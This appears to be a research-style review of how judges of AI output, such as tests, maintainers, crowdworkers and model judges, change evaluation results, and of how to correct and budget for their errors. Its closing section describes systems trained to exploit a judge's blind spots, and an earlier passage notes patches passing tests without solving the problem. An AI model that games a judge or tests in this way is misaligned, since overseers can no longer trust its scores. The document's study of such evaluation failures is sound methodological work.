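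However, the outcome has to reflect the quality being judged. In the court study, the students' scores for thorough reasoning barely correlated (0.08) with whether GPT-5.4 predicted the court's decision correctly. But the court found a violation in 77% of the cases, so a model could be right most of the time by always predicting one, and the low correlation doesn't show that the students judged reasoning poorly. A better outcome might be whether lawyers who read the model's analysis make fewer mistakes in their own.

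When real outcomes would take years to collect, evaluators can plant errors in good outputs and check whether the judge's scores fall. Li and colleagues describe a study in which Claude Opus 4.6 agreed well with people on original medical concepts (kappa of 0.78) but poorly on ones the researchers had altered (0.24). This kind of test shows only whether a judge notices the planted errors, so evaluators should base them on failures that have already harmed users.

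## How much does the choice of judge change the result?

A judge can be wrong about many individual outputs and still rank AI systems correctly. Some evaluators therefore think judges differ in strictness, so changing the judge raises or lowers every score but leaves the best system first. In the court study, for example, law students and model judges ranked the three prompts in the same order. Other evaluators argue that a judge's mistakes help some systems more than others, so a different judge could pick another winner or make progress look faster or slower. Both happen, and simple arithmetic shows when to expect each.

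### Equal and unequal errors

Suppose system A truly answers 60% of questions correctly and system B 55%. The judge wrongly passes 10% of bad answers and wrongly fails 10% of good ones. The score it reports is:

reported score = true score × (1 − false-reject rate) + (1 − true score) × false-accept rate

A gets 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.58, and B gets 0.55 × 0.90 + 0.45 × 0.10 = 0.54. A still leads, but by four points instead of five. When the error rates are the same for both systems, the reported gap equals the true gap multiplied by 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, which is 0.8 here. The order would reverse only if the two rates added up to more than 100%, which would mean the judge passed bad answers more often than good ones.

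Now suppose B's wrong answers are more persuasive than A's, and the judge passes 25% of them. B's score rises to 0.495 + 0.1125 = 0.6075, or about 61%, and B wins. The two systems would tie if the judge passed about 19% of B's wrong answers. A bigger lead in true accuracy is harder to reverse. If B were actually right only 40% of the time, the judge would have to pass 37% of its wrong answers before B caught up.

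A judge's errors shrink the measured gaps between systems when the error rates are the same for every system, but can reverse those gaps when the rates differ. The rates can differ because model judges prefer their own outputs, or because flawed tests happen to suit one system's patches. Evaluators should therefore measure false accepts and false rejects separately for each system they compare.

They can then correct A's reported score by subtracting the false-accept rate and dividing by 0.8, which gives (0.58 − 0.10) / 0.8 = 0.60, the true score. In practice the error rates come from a small labelled sample, and any mistake in them carries over into the corrected score.

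### Tests and maintainers

METR's March 2026 study is the most useful comparison of two judges on the same outputs. It compared the tests in SWE-bench Verified with the judgments of maintainers, the people who decide whether to merge a patch into a project's code. METR recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects, covering 95 of its 500 tasks.

The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, 265 of which had passed the tests. They either accepted a patch or asked for changes, as they normally would, and METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written it. They couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, so METR told them the patches had passed a set of tests. It also asked them not to mark a patch down for lacking tests of its own.

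Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model with a raw rate of 34% got an adjusted rate of 50%. METR counted patches that had failed the tests as rejections.

The adjusted merge rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test-based scores (standard error 2.7 points), so the gap is clearly not due to chance.

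The size of the gap is less certain than the standard error suggests, because the 68% comes from only 47 patches and has a 95% confidence interval of about 54% to 80%. METR's figures imply that, before the adjustment, the models averaged about 58% on the tests and 23% with the maintainers. Dividing that 23% by each end of the interval gives an adjusted maintainer rate of about 29% to 43%, which is 15 to 29 points below the test rate.

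The adjustment also corrects only for good patches that maintainers reject, not for bad ones they accept. In Qi and colleagues' study of AI-written performance fixes, 17 of 28 merged fixes came with tests that also passed on the unfixed code, so those tests couldn't show that the fixes worked. If METR's maintainers accepted some bad patches, the true gap is larger than 24 points.

#### Why maintainers said no

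Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches didn't solve the problem, and some broke other code. Others worked but were poorly written, for example because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its patches passed the tests without solving the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, and GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models.

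The tests' errors were therefore unequal, and they appear to have changed the ranking. METR also converted both sets of verdicts into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need to do tasks at which the model succeeds half the time.

| Model | Time horizon with tests | Time horizon with maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
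| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes first with either judge, but GPT-5 drops from second place to joint last. The individual figures are rough, because the benchmark's tasks don't vary much in length and METR had to extrapolate. METR is confident only that tests produce much longer horizons than maintainers do.

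#### Whether progress looked slower

The adjusted merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores. The evidence for this slower rise is much weaker than the evidence for the gap itself, because the standard error is 5.5 points and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 20. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn, one of the three projects, the maintainers' merge rates rose faster than the test scores, though that result is also noisy.

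Even if the difference is real, the maintainers didn't necessarily see less improvement. METR's figures imply gains of about 28 percentage points a year on the tests and 18 with the maintainers. But the models' average score was lower with the maintainers, at about 33% after adjustment, compared with 58% on the tests. Relative to those averages, both scores rose by roughly half each year. A judge that always rejected the same share of passing patches would produce this pattern.

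#### Limits and later work

METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor normally revises a patch after review. A better prompt might also have fixed many of the style problems. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025. Some maintainers may also have recognised the human patches, which were already part of their projects.

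Nobody seems to have repeated the study with 2026 models. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest follow-up, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells coding agents. More than 20 open-source developers wrote 150 tasks for projects they maintain and listed the conditions, called blockers, that a patch must meet before they would merge it. Tests, style checks and a model judge check whether a patch meets these conditions.

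In one task graded by such a judge, Claude Opus 4.8 had to send every warning message in a program through a new function. For multi-line warnings, it used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly. The program's output was exactly as requested, but the judge failed the patch on a blocker because a later change to the function would affect only the first line of those warnings.

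Opus 4.8 led, averaging 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50, where GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. These figures neither confirm nor contradict METR's gap, because the tasks are different and the developers deliberately made them hard. They are also no longer the latest, since Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that Cognition's leaderboard has moved to version 2.0.

Real projects also reject patches for reasons that neither study covers. Lamb (2026), in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, describes the large number of AI-written patches sent to the database project Apache DataFusion. Many contained correct code that solved the wrong problem, or one that nobody had. A benchmark can't detect this, because the model is given the problem to solve.

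For *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), Rahman, Alam and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners with code review experience. Their willingness to review AI-written code depended partly on whether someone had explained the change and would take responsibility for it after the merge. METR's maintainers judged only whether the patch was good enough, so an evaluator who wants to predict real merge rates would also have to account for the contributor's part in the process.

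### Professional translators and the original judges

Changing the judges reordered machine translation systems much more. WMT is a yearly competition whose organisers have people score the entries. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (*Experts, Errors, and Context*, 2021) had professional translators rejudge the leading entries from 2020, along with several human translations.

Instead of giving an overall mark, the translators highlighted up to five errors in each segment, usually a sentence, and classified each one by type and severity. A major error, such as a mistranslation that changes the meaning, added 5 points and a minor one added 1. A minor punctuation error added 0.1, and a segment too garbled to analyse added 25. Three translators marked each segment, and the system with the fewest points ranked first.

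WMT's original judges scored segments from 0 to 100. For Chinese to English, they were crowdworkers, who ranked one human translation last of nine entries. The professionals ranked it first and moved the DiDi system from second to eighth. For English to German, the original judges were researchers and translators, who ranked a human translation that deliberately paraphrased the text last of ten. The professionals ranked it third, ahead of all seven machine systems.

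The ranking of the machine systems changed less. Both sets of judges ranked VolcTrans as the best machine system for Chinese to English, but the top two swapped places for English to German. The two sets of judges agreed on which machine system was better in 18 of 28 possible pairs for Chinese to English and 14 of 21 for English to German, compared with the half expected by chance.

The professionals' expertise may not explain the whole change, because their method also differed from WMT's in several ways. WMT collected less than one usable rating per segment on average, and its crowdworkers compared each output with a reference translation instead of the Chinese original.

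To separate the effect of the raters, Freitag and colleagues had crowdworkers and professionals use the same scale from 0 to 6. The professionals again placed every human translation above every machine system. For Chinese, the crowdworkers put a machine system first and one of the two human translations seventh of ten. Their scores were also much closer together. For German, the crowd's averages ran from 4.85 to 5.31 and the professionals' from 3.32 to 5.16. Equal errors produce this kind of shrinkage. The crowd gave one rating per segment and the professionals gave three, but averaging over more than 1,400 segments should remove most of the extra noise in the crowd's scores.

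The researchers suggest that crowdworkers prefer literal translations because they are easier to check. That bias would hurt the paraphrased translation most. But the crowdworkers ranked that translation fifth, while WMT's mix of researchers and translators ranked it last. Knowing both languages evidently isn't enough, and having to point to a specific error probably makes it harder to mark down a translation just for being unusual.

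WMT has since moved towards error marking. In 2024 it adopted a lighter method for its main evaluation, in which raters highlight errors and then give an overall score.

### Four ways of asking people

The question that evaluators ask can matter as well as the people who answer it. Popp, Keck and colleagues, in *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, compared four rating methods at Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. Twenty people, five for each method, judged answers by four models to a question about why the organisation conducts listening tests. The totals in the paper's appendix give these rankings:

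| Method | GPT-4 | Llama 2 70B | Mistral 7B | Luminous Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from 1 to 5 | 1st | 2nd | 4th | 3rd |
| Yes or no for each quality | 1st | 2nd | 4th | 3rd |
| Better of two answers | 1st | 3rd | 4th | 2nd |
| Best and worst of four answers | 1st | 3rd | 2nd | 4th |

The paper's text puts Mistral last under every method, but the appendix puts it second in the bottom row.

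The experiment is too small to show that a clear winner stays first when the method changes while the places below it shift, though the table suggests it. Different people used each method, so the lower places may have changed because of the people. Many of the differences are also tiny. With yes-or-no questions, for example, Llama got 53 points out of 100 and Luminous got 51. Popp and colleagues say that five raters per method are too few for meaningful comparisons between models.

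GPT-4's lead depends heavily on which answers the researchers selected. They used one of the best and one of the worst of each model's twenty answers. Both of GPT-4's were decent, while the bad answer from Luminous consisted only of the letters A to E. If the researchers had counted only each model's better answer, GPT-4 would have come last under three of the four methods and third under the other. Evaluators should therefore consider the choice of outputs at least as carefully as the choice of judge.

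### Which decisions survive a change of judge

A buyer who is choosing between models needs only the right order. The choice of judge usually doesn't change that order if one model has a large lead and the judge has no particular reason to favour it. The order is much less reliable when the models are close, as GPT-5's fall in METR's study suggests. The buyer can have a different kind of judge score the same outputs from the top two or three models. If both judges prefer the same model, the choice is probably sound. Otherwise, the buyer has to decide which judge's standard is closer to the work the model will do. Passing the tests may be enough for a throwaway script, but code that a team will maintain for years also has to satisfy its maintainers.

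A judge can be wrong about every model's level and still give a fair picture of growth, but only if its errors stay the same over time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found something similar for a different source of error, the estimates of how long people take to do each task. A systematic error in these estimates could change the models' time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

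It is riskier to assume that progress on tasks a program can check carries over to tasks that people have to judge. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest update, which added more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the models kept improving quickly on tasks with automatic checks. But METR's staff judged none of the new AI evaluations that the models designed to be useful. This could mean that the models are worse at such work or that people are stricter judges than programs. To find out, someone would have to score the same outputs both ways, as METR did with the patches.

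Decisions that depend on a fixed threshold are the most sensitive to the choice of judge, because they use the score itself and not just the ranking of models. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards once a model can complete 20% of a set of dangerous tasks. A judge that wrongly fails a tenth of successful attempts might still rank a dozen models perfectly, but it would give a model that truly completes 22% a score of 19.8%, and the developer wouldn't add the safeguards.

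Whether false rejects or false accepts are more dangerous depends on what the evaluation measures. False rejects make a model look safer than it is when the evaluation measures harmful abilities, and false accepts have the same effect when it measures good behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests.

Claims that a machine has matched people also depend on whether the judge can detect a difference. In 2018, a research team claimed that its Chinese-to-English system had reached human quality because bilingual crowdworkers rated its translations about the same as a professional's. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) questions this conclusion, partly because of the choice of raters. The shrinkage in the crowd's scores shows why that choice matters. If a judge makes every gap smaller, a real difference between a person and a machine can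 become too small to detect, and the evaluator may wrongly conclude that they perform equally well.

Reviewers can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold when the evidence is close to it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low. But after access to extensive non-public data, METR considers it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. A developer can prepare for such disputes by naming the judge when it sets the threshold, measuring the judge's error rates beforehand, and treating the threshold as crossed if it falls within the confidence interval of the score corrected for those errors.

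## What does a fixed budget buy: many cheap judgements or a few expensive ones?

Measuring a judge's error rates takes expert verdicts, and few evaluators can afford many. For the price of one hour of an expert's time, a cheap model judge can score more than 100,000 short outputs. A fixed budget can therefore buy a few verdicts that are probably right or a very large number of less reliable ones.

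People who prefer experts point out that a million verdicts from a biased judge are still biased. Others reply that a hundred expert verdicts give such a rough estimate that many verdicts from a slightly biased judge will usually come closer. Which side is right depends on the budget and the judge. Combining the two kinds of verdict often works better than relying on either alone.

### Prices and times

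Mercor, which hires professionals to train and evaluate AI models, claims to pay its contractors an average of $86 an hour (Fortune, 2026). Its listing for an *Expert Model Trainer* offers $50 to $140. Clients presumably pay more than the contractors receive. GDPval's graders took 109 minutes over a first review, which would cost about $156 at Mercor's average rate.

Crowdworkers are much cheaper. Prolific sets a minimum of $8 an hour and recommends at least $12 (*What is your pricing?*). It adds a fee of 42.857% for companies and 33.3% for universities and non-profits, so a company that pays workers $12 an hour spends $17.14. Prolific calculates the hourly rate from the median time workers take, so an evaluator can't cut the cost by underestimating how long the task is. Workers in Gienapp and colleagues' study took 25 minutes on average to compare 15 pairs of texts, which would cost about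 48 cents a pair at $17.14 an hour.

Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* lists prices from $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. At those prices, a judgement by a model judge using 3,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens would cost about a twentieth of a cent. *JudgeLM* (2023) put the cost of 100,000 judgements by GPT-4 at about $4,000, or 4 cents each.

The price rises quickly if the judge is larger or reasons for longer. Anthropic charges $4 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, 40 times Haiku's lowest rate. In *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, Willison (2026) had Haiku draw the same picture at different levels of effort. The lowest level took 7 seconds and cost 0.09 cents, while the highest took over five minutes and cost 3.4 cents. Haiku's prices are also five times higher for inputs above 100,000 tokens, which matters when scoring long records of an agent's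 work. Cost can still limit a study. Kumar and colleagues dropped Claude Sonnet 5 as a fourth judge from their test on news summaries because it was too expensive.

The cost of running tests depends on how long the software takes to run. If a rented machine costs 20 cents an hour (an illustrative price), a six-minute test suite costs two cents. Comparing a short answer with a reference by simple rules takes a fraction of a second and costs practically nothing.

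Dev and colleagues compared the cost of people and a model on the same work for RAND. The crowd prices assume that crowdworkers would take as long as RAND's own non-experts:

| Judge | 47 essays | 48 biology answers |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's non-experts, at $60 an hour | $300, 5 hours | $240, 4 hours |
| Non-experts at crowd rates | $79.90, 5 hours | $63.98, 4 hours |
| GPT-4.1 | $0.19, 10 seconds | $0.16, 16 seconds |

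The model was at least 1,500 times cheaper than RAND's staff and at least 400 times cheaper than people paid crowd rates. RAND reports a ratio of 726 for the essays at crowd rates, but its own figures give about 420. The model prices date from July 2025.

These ratios leave out the cost of expert grading. Dev and colleagues assume that expert-graded answers already exist, but without them nobody could have checked whether GPT-4.1 was accurate.

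### Set-up costs

Answer keys, tests and rubrics all take work before anyone can score a single output. Evaluators can spread this cost over every output they score:

cost per judgement = set-up cost / number of outputs scored + running cost

The financial professionals in Krumdick and colleagues' study took about an hour to write each question and its solution. At $86 an hour, their 160 questions would cost $13,760. That is $17.20 per output if an evaluator tests five models, and 86 cents per output with 100 models. If an expert would charge $50 to grade each answer directly, writing the questions and solutions is cheaper once the evaluator tests at least two models.

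Some set-up costs recur, such as repairing keys and tests or validating a model judge again after a change.

Expert grading needs less preparation, but it is hard to extend. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of business decisions for European executives, relied on human evaluators and notes as a limitation that a new group of them would produce different results. Newer models can't feasibly be added without repeating the whole study, because the original experts are no longer available. This matters little to a company making a single purchase, but a developer who tests a new version every week would have the problem almost immediately.

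### Bias and variance

The error in an estimated score has two parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance / n

A judge's bias is the difference between the score it would report over unlimited outputs and the true score. Variance measures how much its individual verdicts differ from one another. Buying verdicts on more independently chosen outputs reduces the error due to variance but leaves the bias unchanged.

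Suppose a system gets 60% of its outputs right and an evaluator has $5,000 to estimate that rate. Assume for illustration that experts charge $50 per verdict and are always right. The budget then buys 100 verdicts. Each pass-or-fail verdict has a variance of 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24, so the standard error of the estimate, roughly its typical distance from the true rate, is the square root of 0.24 / 100, or about 0.049.

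The model judge passes 10% of bad outputs and fails 10% of good ones, so its average pass rate is 0.58 when the true rate is 0.60. At a tenth of a cent per verdict, 100,000 verdicts cost $100 and give an estimate with a standard error below 0.002, provided the evaluator has that many outputs to score. Almost all of the error in that estimate comes from the judge's bias of 0.02.

The model judge is therefore the better choice at this budget. The experts' estimate would be off by more than two points about 61% of the time. The evaluator would need 600 expert verdicts, costing $30,000, to reduce their standard error to 0.02. Above $30,000, the experts are more accurate no matter how many outputs the model scores.

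But the evaluator can't tell from the figure of 0.58 that the bias is only two points. The bias also depends on how often the system is right. If it were right 90% of the time, the same judge would give 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.82, which is eight points too low. A hundred expert verdicts, with a standard error of 0.03, would then clearly be the better choice.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* how an imperfect judge usually overstates the scores of weak systems and understates those of strong ones. The crossover point depends on how often the judge passes wrong answers and how often it fails right ones. For example, a judge that passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones overstates the score of any system whose true accuracy is below 75%.

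An evaluator who buys expert verdicts also has to decide whether to get one or two per output. A second verdict on the same output adds less information than a verdict on a new one, because experts tend to agree. If the correlation between two experts' verdicts is 0.5, getting two verdicts on each of 50 outputs gives a standard error of 0.060, compared with 0.049 for one verdict on each of 100 outputs. For measuring a system's overall score, it is better to get one verdict on most outputs and a second on only enough of them to measure agreement.

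### Two ways to correct a cheap judge

The evaluator can use both judges by having experts score 100 of the outputs the model has scored, then using the experts' scores to correct the model's score on the full set.

One correction, used earlier to recover system A's true score, works backwards from the judge's error rates. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978, and Lee and colleagues apply it to model judges:

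true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of good outputs the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad outputs it fails. Both are 0.90 here, so 0.58 becomes (0.58 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.60.

About 60 of the 100 double-scored outputs would be good and 40 bad, so the evaluator would estimate each error rate from a few dozen outputs. The corrected score then has a standard error of about 0.038 under Lee and colleagues' variance formula.

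The other correction is *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), a method for combining a small number of trusted labels with many machine predictions. It needs no error rates:

corrected rate = model's average on all outputs + average of (expert verdict − model verdict) on the double-scored outputs

A pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0. Of the 60 good outputs in the double-scored set, the model wrongly fails about 6, each with a difference of +1. Of the 40 bad ones, it wrongly passes about 4, each with a difference of −1. The difference is 0 for the other 90 outputs. The average difference is (6 − 4) / 100 = 0.02, so the corrected pass rate is 0.58 + 0.02 = 0.60.

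The method reduces the effect of luck in choosing the sample. Suppose the 100 outputs happen to be unusually good and the experts pass 66 of them. The expert sample alone would give a score of 0.66. But the model would also pass more of these outputs than usual, perhaps 64, so the average difference would still be 0.02 and the corrected rate would still be 0.60. Only the variation in the model's mistakes remains. The variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a standard error of about 0.032 here.

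*PPI++* (2023) refines the method by reducing the weight on the model's verdicts when they predict the experts' verdicts poorly. With a large enough sample, it is essentially never worse than using the expert labels alone. This is how the methods compare in the example:

| Method | Average estimate | Typical error with 100 expert verdicts | Expert verdicts needed for a typical error of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
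| Experts alone | 0.60 | 0.049 | 600 |
| Model alone | 0.58 | 0.020 | none |
| Correction for estimated error rates | 0.60 | 0.038 | about 350 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.60 | 0.032 | about 250 |
| PPI++ | 0.60 | 0.030 | about 220 |

With only 100 labels, the uncorrected model is still the most accurate method in the table because its bias is so small. But correction is usually worth paying for, because without labels the evaluator cannot tell whether the bias is two points or eight. The corrected estimate also keeps improving as the evaluator buys more labels.

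#### Which outputs the experts should score

Chen and colleagues proved that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan and Gladen's correction. They assumed that the evaluator chose the double-scored outputs at random from the outputs being evaluated.

Evaluators often have reasons not to choose the double-scored outputs at random, such as wanting enough bad outputs to measure false accepts. Suppose the double-scored set has 20 good outputs and 80 bad ones. The experts would pass 20% of them and the model 26%, an average difference of −0.06. Prediction-powered inference would then lower the estimate from 0.58 to 0.52, further from the true pass rate. Rogan and Gladen's formula would still give 0.60, because the model's error rates are the same in both sets. Lee and colleagues recommend the formula for this reason.

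The formula can also fail if the chosen bad outputs are easier or harder to recognise than ordinary ones. Planted errors are often more obvious than real ones, so using them would overstate the judge's specificity. A random sample is the safest choice when the budget allows.

### How many expert labels a correction can save

In the example, prediction-powered inference makes 100 expert labels as informative as about 240, and PPI++ makes them as informative as about 270. These gains depend on the judge being right 90% of the time and the system only 60%.

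Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that when a model judge is no more accurate than the system it scores, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half, even with unlimited model judgements. The proof applies to pass-or-fail verdicts on randomly chosen outputs, from a judge that is correct at least half the time.

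The savings depend on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. The most that a correction can multiply the value of each expert label is:

maximum gain = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

When the judge is no more accurate than the system, ρ² can't exceed 0.5, so the gain can't exceed 2.

Suppose the same judge assesses a better system, one that gets 90 of 100 outputs right. The judge correctly fails 9 of the 10 bad outputs but also fails 9 of the 90 good ones, so half of its "fail" verdicts are wrong. It is still right 90% of the time, but its verdicts are much less informative about which outputs are bad, so the maximum gain falls from about 2.7 to 1.6.

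A judge with high agreement may still not save any expert labels. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time and a judge passes 95% of its outputs at random. The judge's verdicts match the truth 90.5% of the time, and its average score is correct. But the verdicts contain no information about which outputs are right, so the evaluator would need just as many expert labels as without the judge.

Dorner and colleagues also tested older models on multiple-choice questions and on MT-Bench. The possible gain stayed below 2 except when strong models judged a much weaker one, and it was often far below 2. The proof also applies to newer judges, because it depends on how accurate the judge is relative to the system. It also covers crowdworkers whose majority verdict is less accurate than the system.

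The maximum gain is higher when checking an answer is easier than producing one. It rises from 2 to 4 if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system. A judge with a correct reference answer could well be that accurate.

Lee and colleagues found that experts alone can beat a corrected judge. They estimated error rates for seven model judges on Chatbot Arena comparisons, treating users' votes as the truth. None was accurate enough for Rogan and Gladen's correction to beat using the human votes alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. Under their formula, a judge with two equal error rates needs each to be below about 15% for the correction to help. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

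This result depends partly on the correction method. PPI++ can reduce the weight on a poor judge to nearly zero, so at worst it should do about as well as human votes alone. But users' votes contain noise that no judge can predict, so the savings here would probably be small with any method.

### Reporting the uncertainty

Scoring more outputs with a biased judge makes the result look more certain without making it more accurate. In the example, an ordinary 95% confidence interval around the model's score would be about 0.577 to 0.583, which excludes the true rate of 0.60. After prediction-powered inference, the interval is about 0.54 to 0.66. The wider interval is more trustworthy because it includes the uncertainty in the correction.

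When Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with known errors, ordinary confidence intervals almost never contained the true rate, while intervals that allowed for both sources of error contained it about 95% of the time. Such intervals can be wide. On Chatbot Arena, they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide on average when a tenth of the human votes were used for the correction.

Evaluators can estimate how many expert verdicts a study needs before paying for any. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and software for calculating the number, given the model's accuracy. Suppose the evaluator wants an 80% chance of showing that the system in the example, which is right 60% of the time, exceeds a 55% target. That would take roughly 750 verdicts using experts alone, or 280 with PPI++. At $50 per verdict, the difference is over $23,000.

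Comparisons between systems are riskier because a judge's error rates can differ from one system to another. Labelling a separate set of 100 outputs for each of ten systems would cost $50,000, so an evaluator may measure the error rates on one system and reuse them for the others. In the earlier example, system B was truly right 55% of the time, but it wrote persuasive wrong answers and the judge passed 25% of them, so its reported score was about 61%. Correcting that score with system A's error rates gives (0.6075 − 0.10) / 0.80, or about 63%. A's corrected score is 60%, so the correction increases B's false lead.

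Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this kind of reversal in real data. Two models answered biology questions, and sharing one set of error rates produced a confident verdict in favour of the wrong model. Fiedler summarises a judge's quality with Youden's J:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that guesses. In the example, J is 0.80 for A and 0.65 for B. For the biology answers, one judge had a J of 0.38 on one model and only 0.09 on the other. The true value for the second model could easily be zero, so the judge may have been guessing there.

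Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and the difference between systems, with confidence intervals for both. Evaluators shouldn't share error rates across systems if the interval for the difference excludes zero. Sharing may still be unsafe when the interval includes zero, because a small sample can easily miss a real difference. Evaluators therefore need some expert labels for every system, which reduces the saving from sharing.

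*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) accounts for the judge's false accepts and false rejects in its estimate, and can use different error rates for different groups of outputs within a single evaluation. This could help if a judge is reliable on short answers but poor on long ones.

### Splitting the budget

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, worked out what share of outputs should go to the expensive judge if the cheap judge scores all of them:

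share = √[(cheap price / expensive price) × D / (V − D)]

For pass-or-fail verdicts, D is the share of outputs on which the two judges disagree, and V is the variance of the expensive judge's verdicts. In the example, D is 0.10, V is 0.24, and a verdict costs a tenth of a cent from the model and $50 from an expert. Experts should then score about 0.4% of the outputs. With $5,000, the model would score about 26,000 outputs for $26, and experts would score about 99 of them. Nearly the whole budget still goes to experts because model verdicts cost so little.

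The result is very different if the cheap judge is a crowd. Suppose three crowdworkers cost $1.50 per output and their majority disagrees with the experts on 20% of outputs. Experts should then score 39% of the outputs, and the standard error would be 0.048, barely below the 0.049 from spending everything on experts. If the crowd disagreed with the experts much more often, paying for it would be a waste of money for this purpose.

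The formula depends on how often the judges disagree, which is difficult to know before buying any expert labels. A small pilot sample can provide a first estimate.

### Layered designs

A layered design runs cheap checks first and sends the uncertain cases to experts, so that experts don't spend time on obvious ones. For code, an evaluator might run the tests, have a model judge read the patches that pass, and send the doubtful ones to a maintainer.

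A common mistake is to have experts check only the outputs that the cheap judge fails, which can make the final score less accurate. Suppose a model judges 1,000 outputs, of which 600 are good. It passes 540 good outputs and 40 bad ones, for a score of 58%, and fails the other 420. Experts then check all 420 failures, at a cost of $21,000, and restore the 60 good outputs among them, which raises the score to 64%. The true figure is 60%, so the score is now four points too high, when the model's own score was only two points too low. This happens even though the experts made no mistakes, because the model's 60 false rejects and 40 false accepts had partly cancelled out, and the experts corrected only the false rejects.

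The remedy is to give every output some chance of an expert check. If experts also check a random tenth of the 580 passes, they will find about four bad ones. Each represents ten outputs, so the evaluator subtracts 40 from the 640 and gets the correct score of 60%. Angelopoulos and colleagues use the same principle in a general formula:

value for one output = model verdict + (expert verdict − model verdict) / probability of an expert check

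The second part counts only if an expert checked the output. The formula's average over all outputs is an unbiased estimate as long as every output had a nonzero chance of being checked.

Experts should check outputs more often when the model judge is more likely to be wrong about them. The best probability of checking an output is proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error. If the judge is wrong on 1% of easy outputs and 36% of hard ones, experts should check the hard ones six times as often, not 36 times. The savings are largest when difficulty varies a lot and the evaluator can predict which outputs are hard. A judge that is confidently wrong makes this prediction unreliable.

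Very low sampling probabilities also make the estimate unstable. If experts check 1% of the easy outputs, each mistake they find counts as a hundred, so one unlucky draw can make the score jump. A higher minimum probability costs more but makes the estimate steadier.

Skipping the random checks is reasonable when earlier evidence shows that one kind of error is very rare. For example, rule-based maths checkers rarely accept a wrong answer. Skipping the checks is riskier with unanimous crowd verdicts, because in the study by Zhang and colleagues an expert might have rejected up to a fifth of the sentences the crowd unanimously accepted.

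A team that only wants to stop bad outputs from reaching users can reasonably spend all its expert time on flagged cases, because it doesn't need an unbiased score. The bias becomes a problem when the team reports the number of failures it found as the product's failure rate.

Random checks are also weak evidence when failures are rare. Suppose a judge flags 110 of 10,000 outputs, and experts check those and a random 100 of the remaining 9,890. If they find nothing wrong in the random sample, as many as 3% of the unflagged outputs, or about 290, could still be failures. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 expert checks with no failures and cost $150,000.

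## Do judges hold up as the systems they score get stronger?

A judge's measured error rates describe the outputs someone checked, and outputs from newer systems may be harder to judge for two separate reasons. Developers may have chosen or trained the systems to score well with that judge, which can make even an excellent judge's verdicts unreliable without the systems becoming more capable. The systems may also have become better at the task than the judge is, which can lead to wrong verdicts even if nobody optimized for the judge's scores.

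### How selection weakens a judge

Suppose a model judge scores 1,000 answers from 1 to 10. It gives a 10 to ten excellent answers and to ten wrong answers whose errors it can't detect. It scores the other 980 correctly, all below 10. Its 1% error rate would look very good in a validation study, but half of the answers with top marks are wrong. If a developer trains the next model to write like those twenty answers, perhaps half of its answers will be wrong in ways the same judge can't detect.

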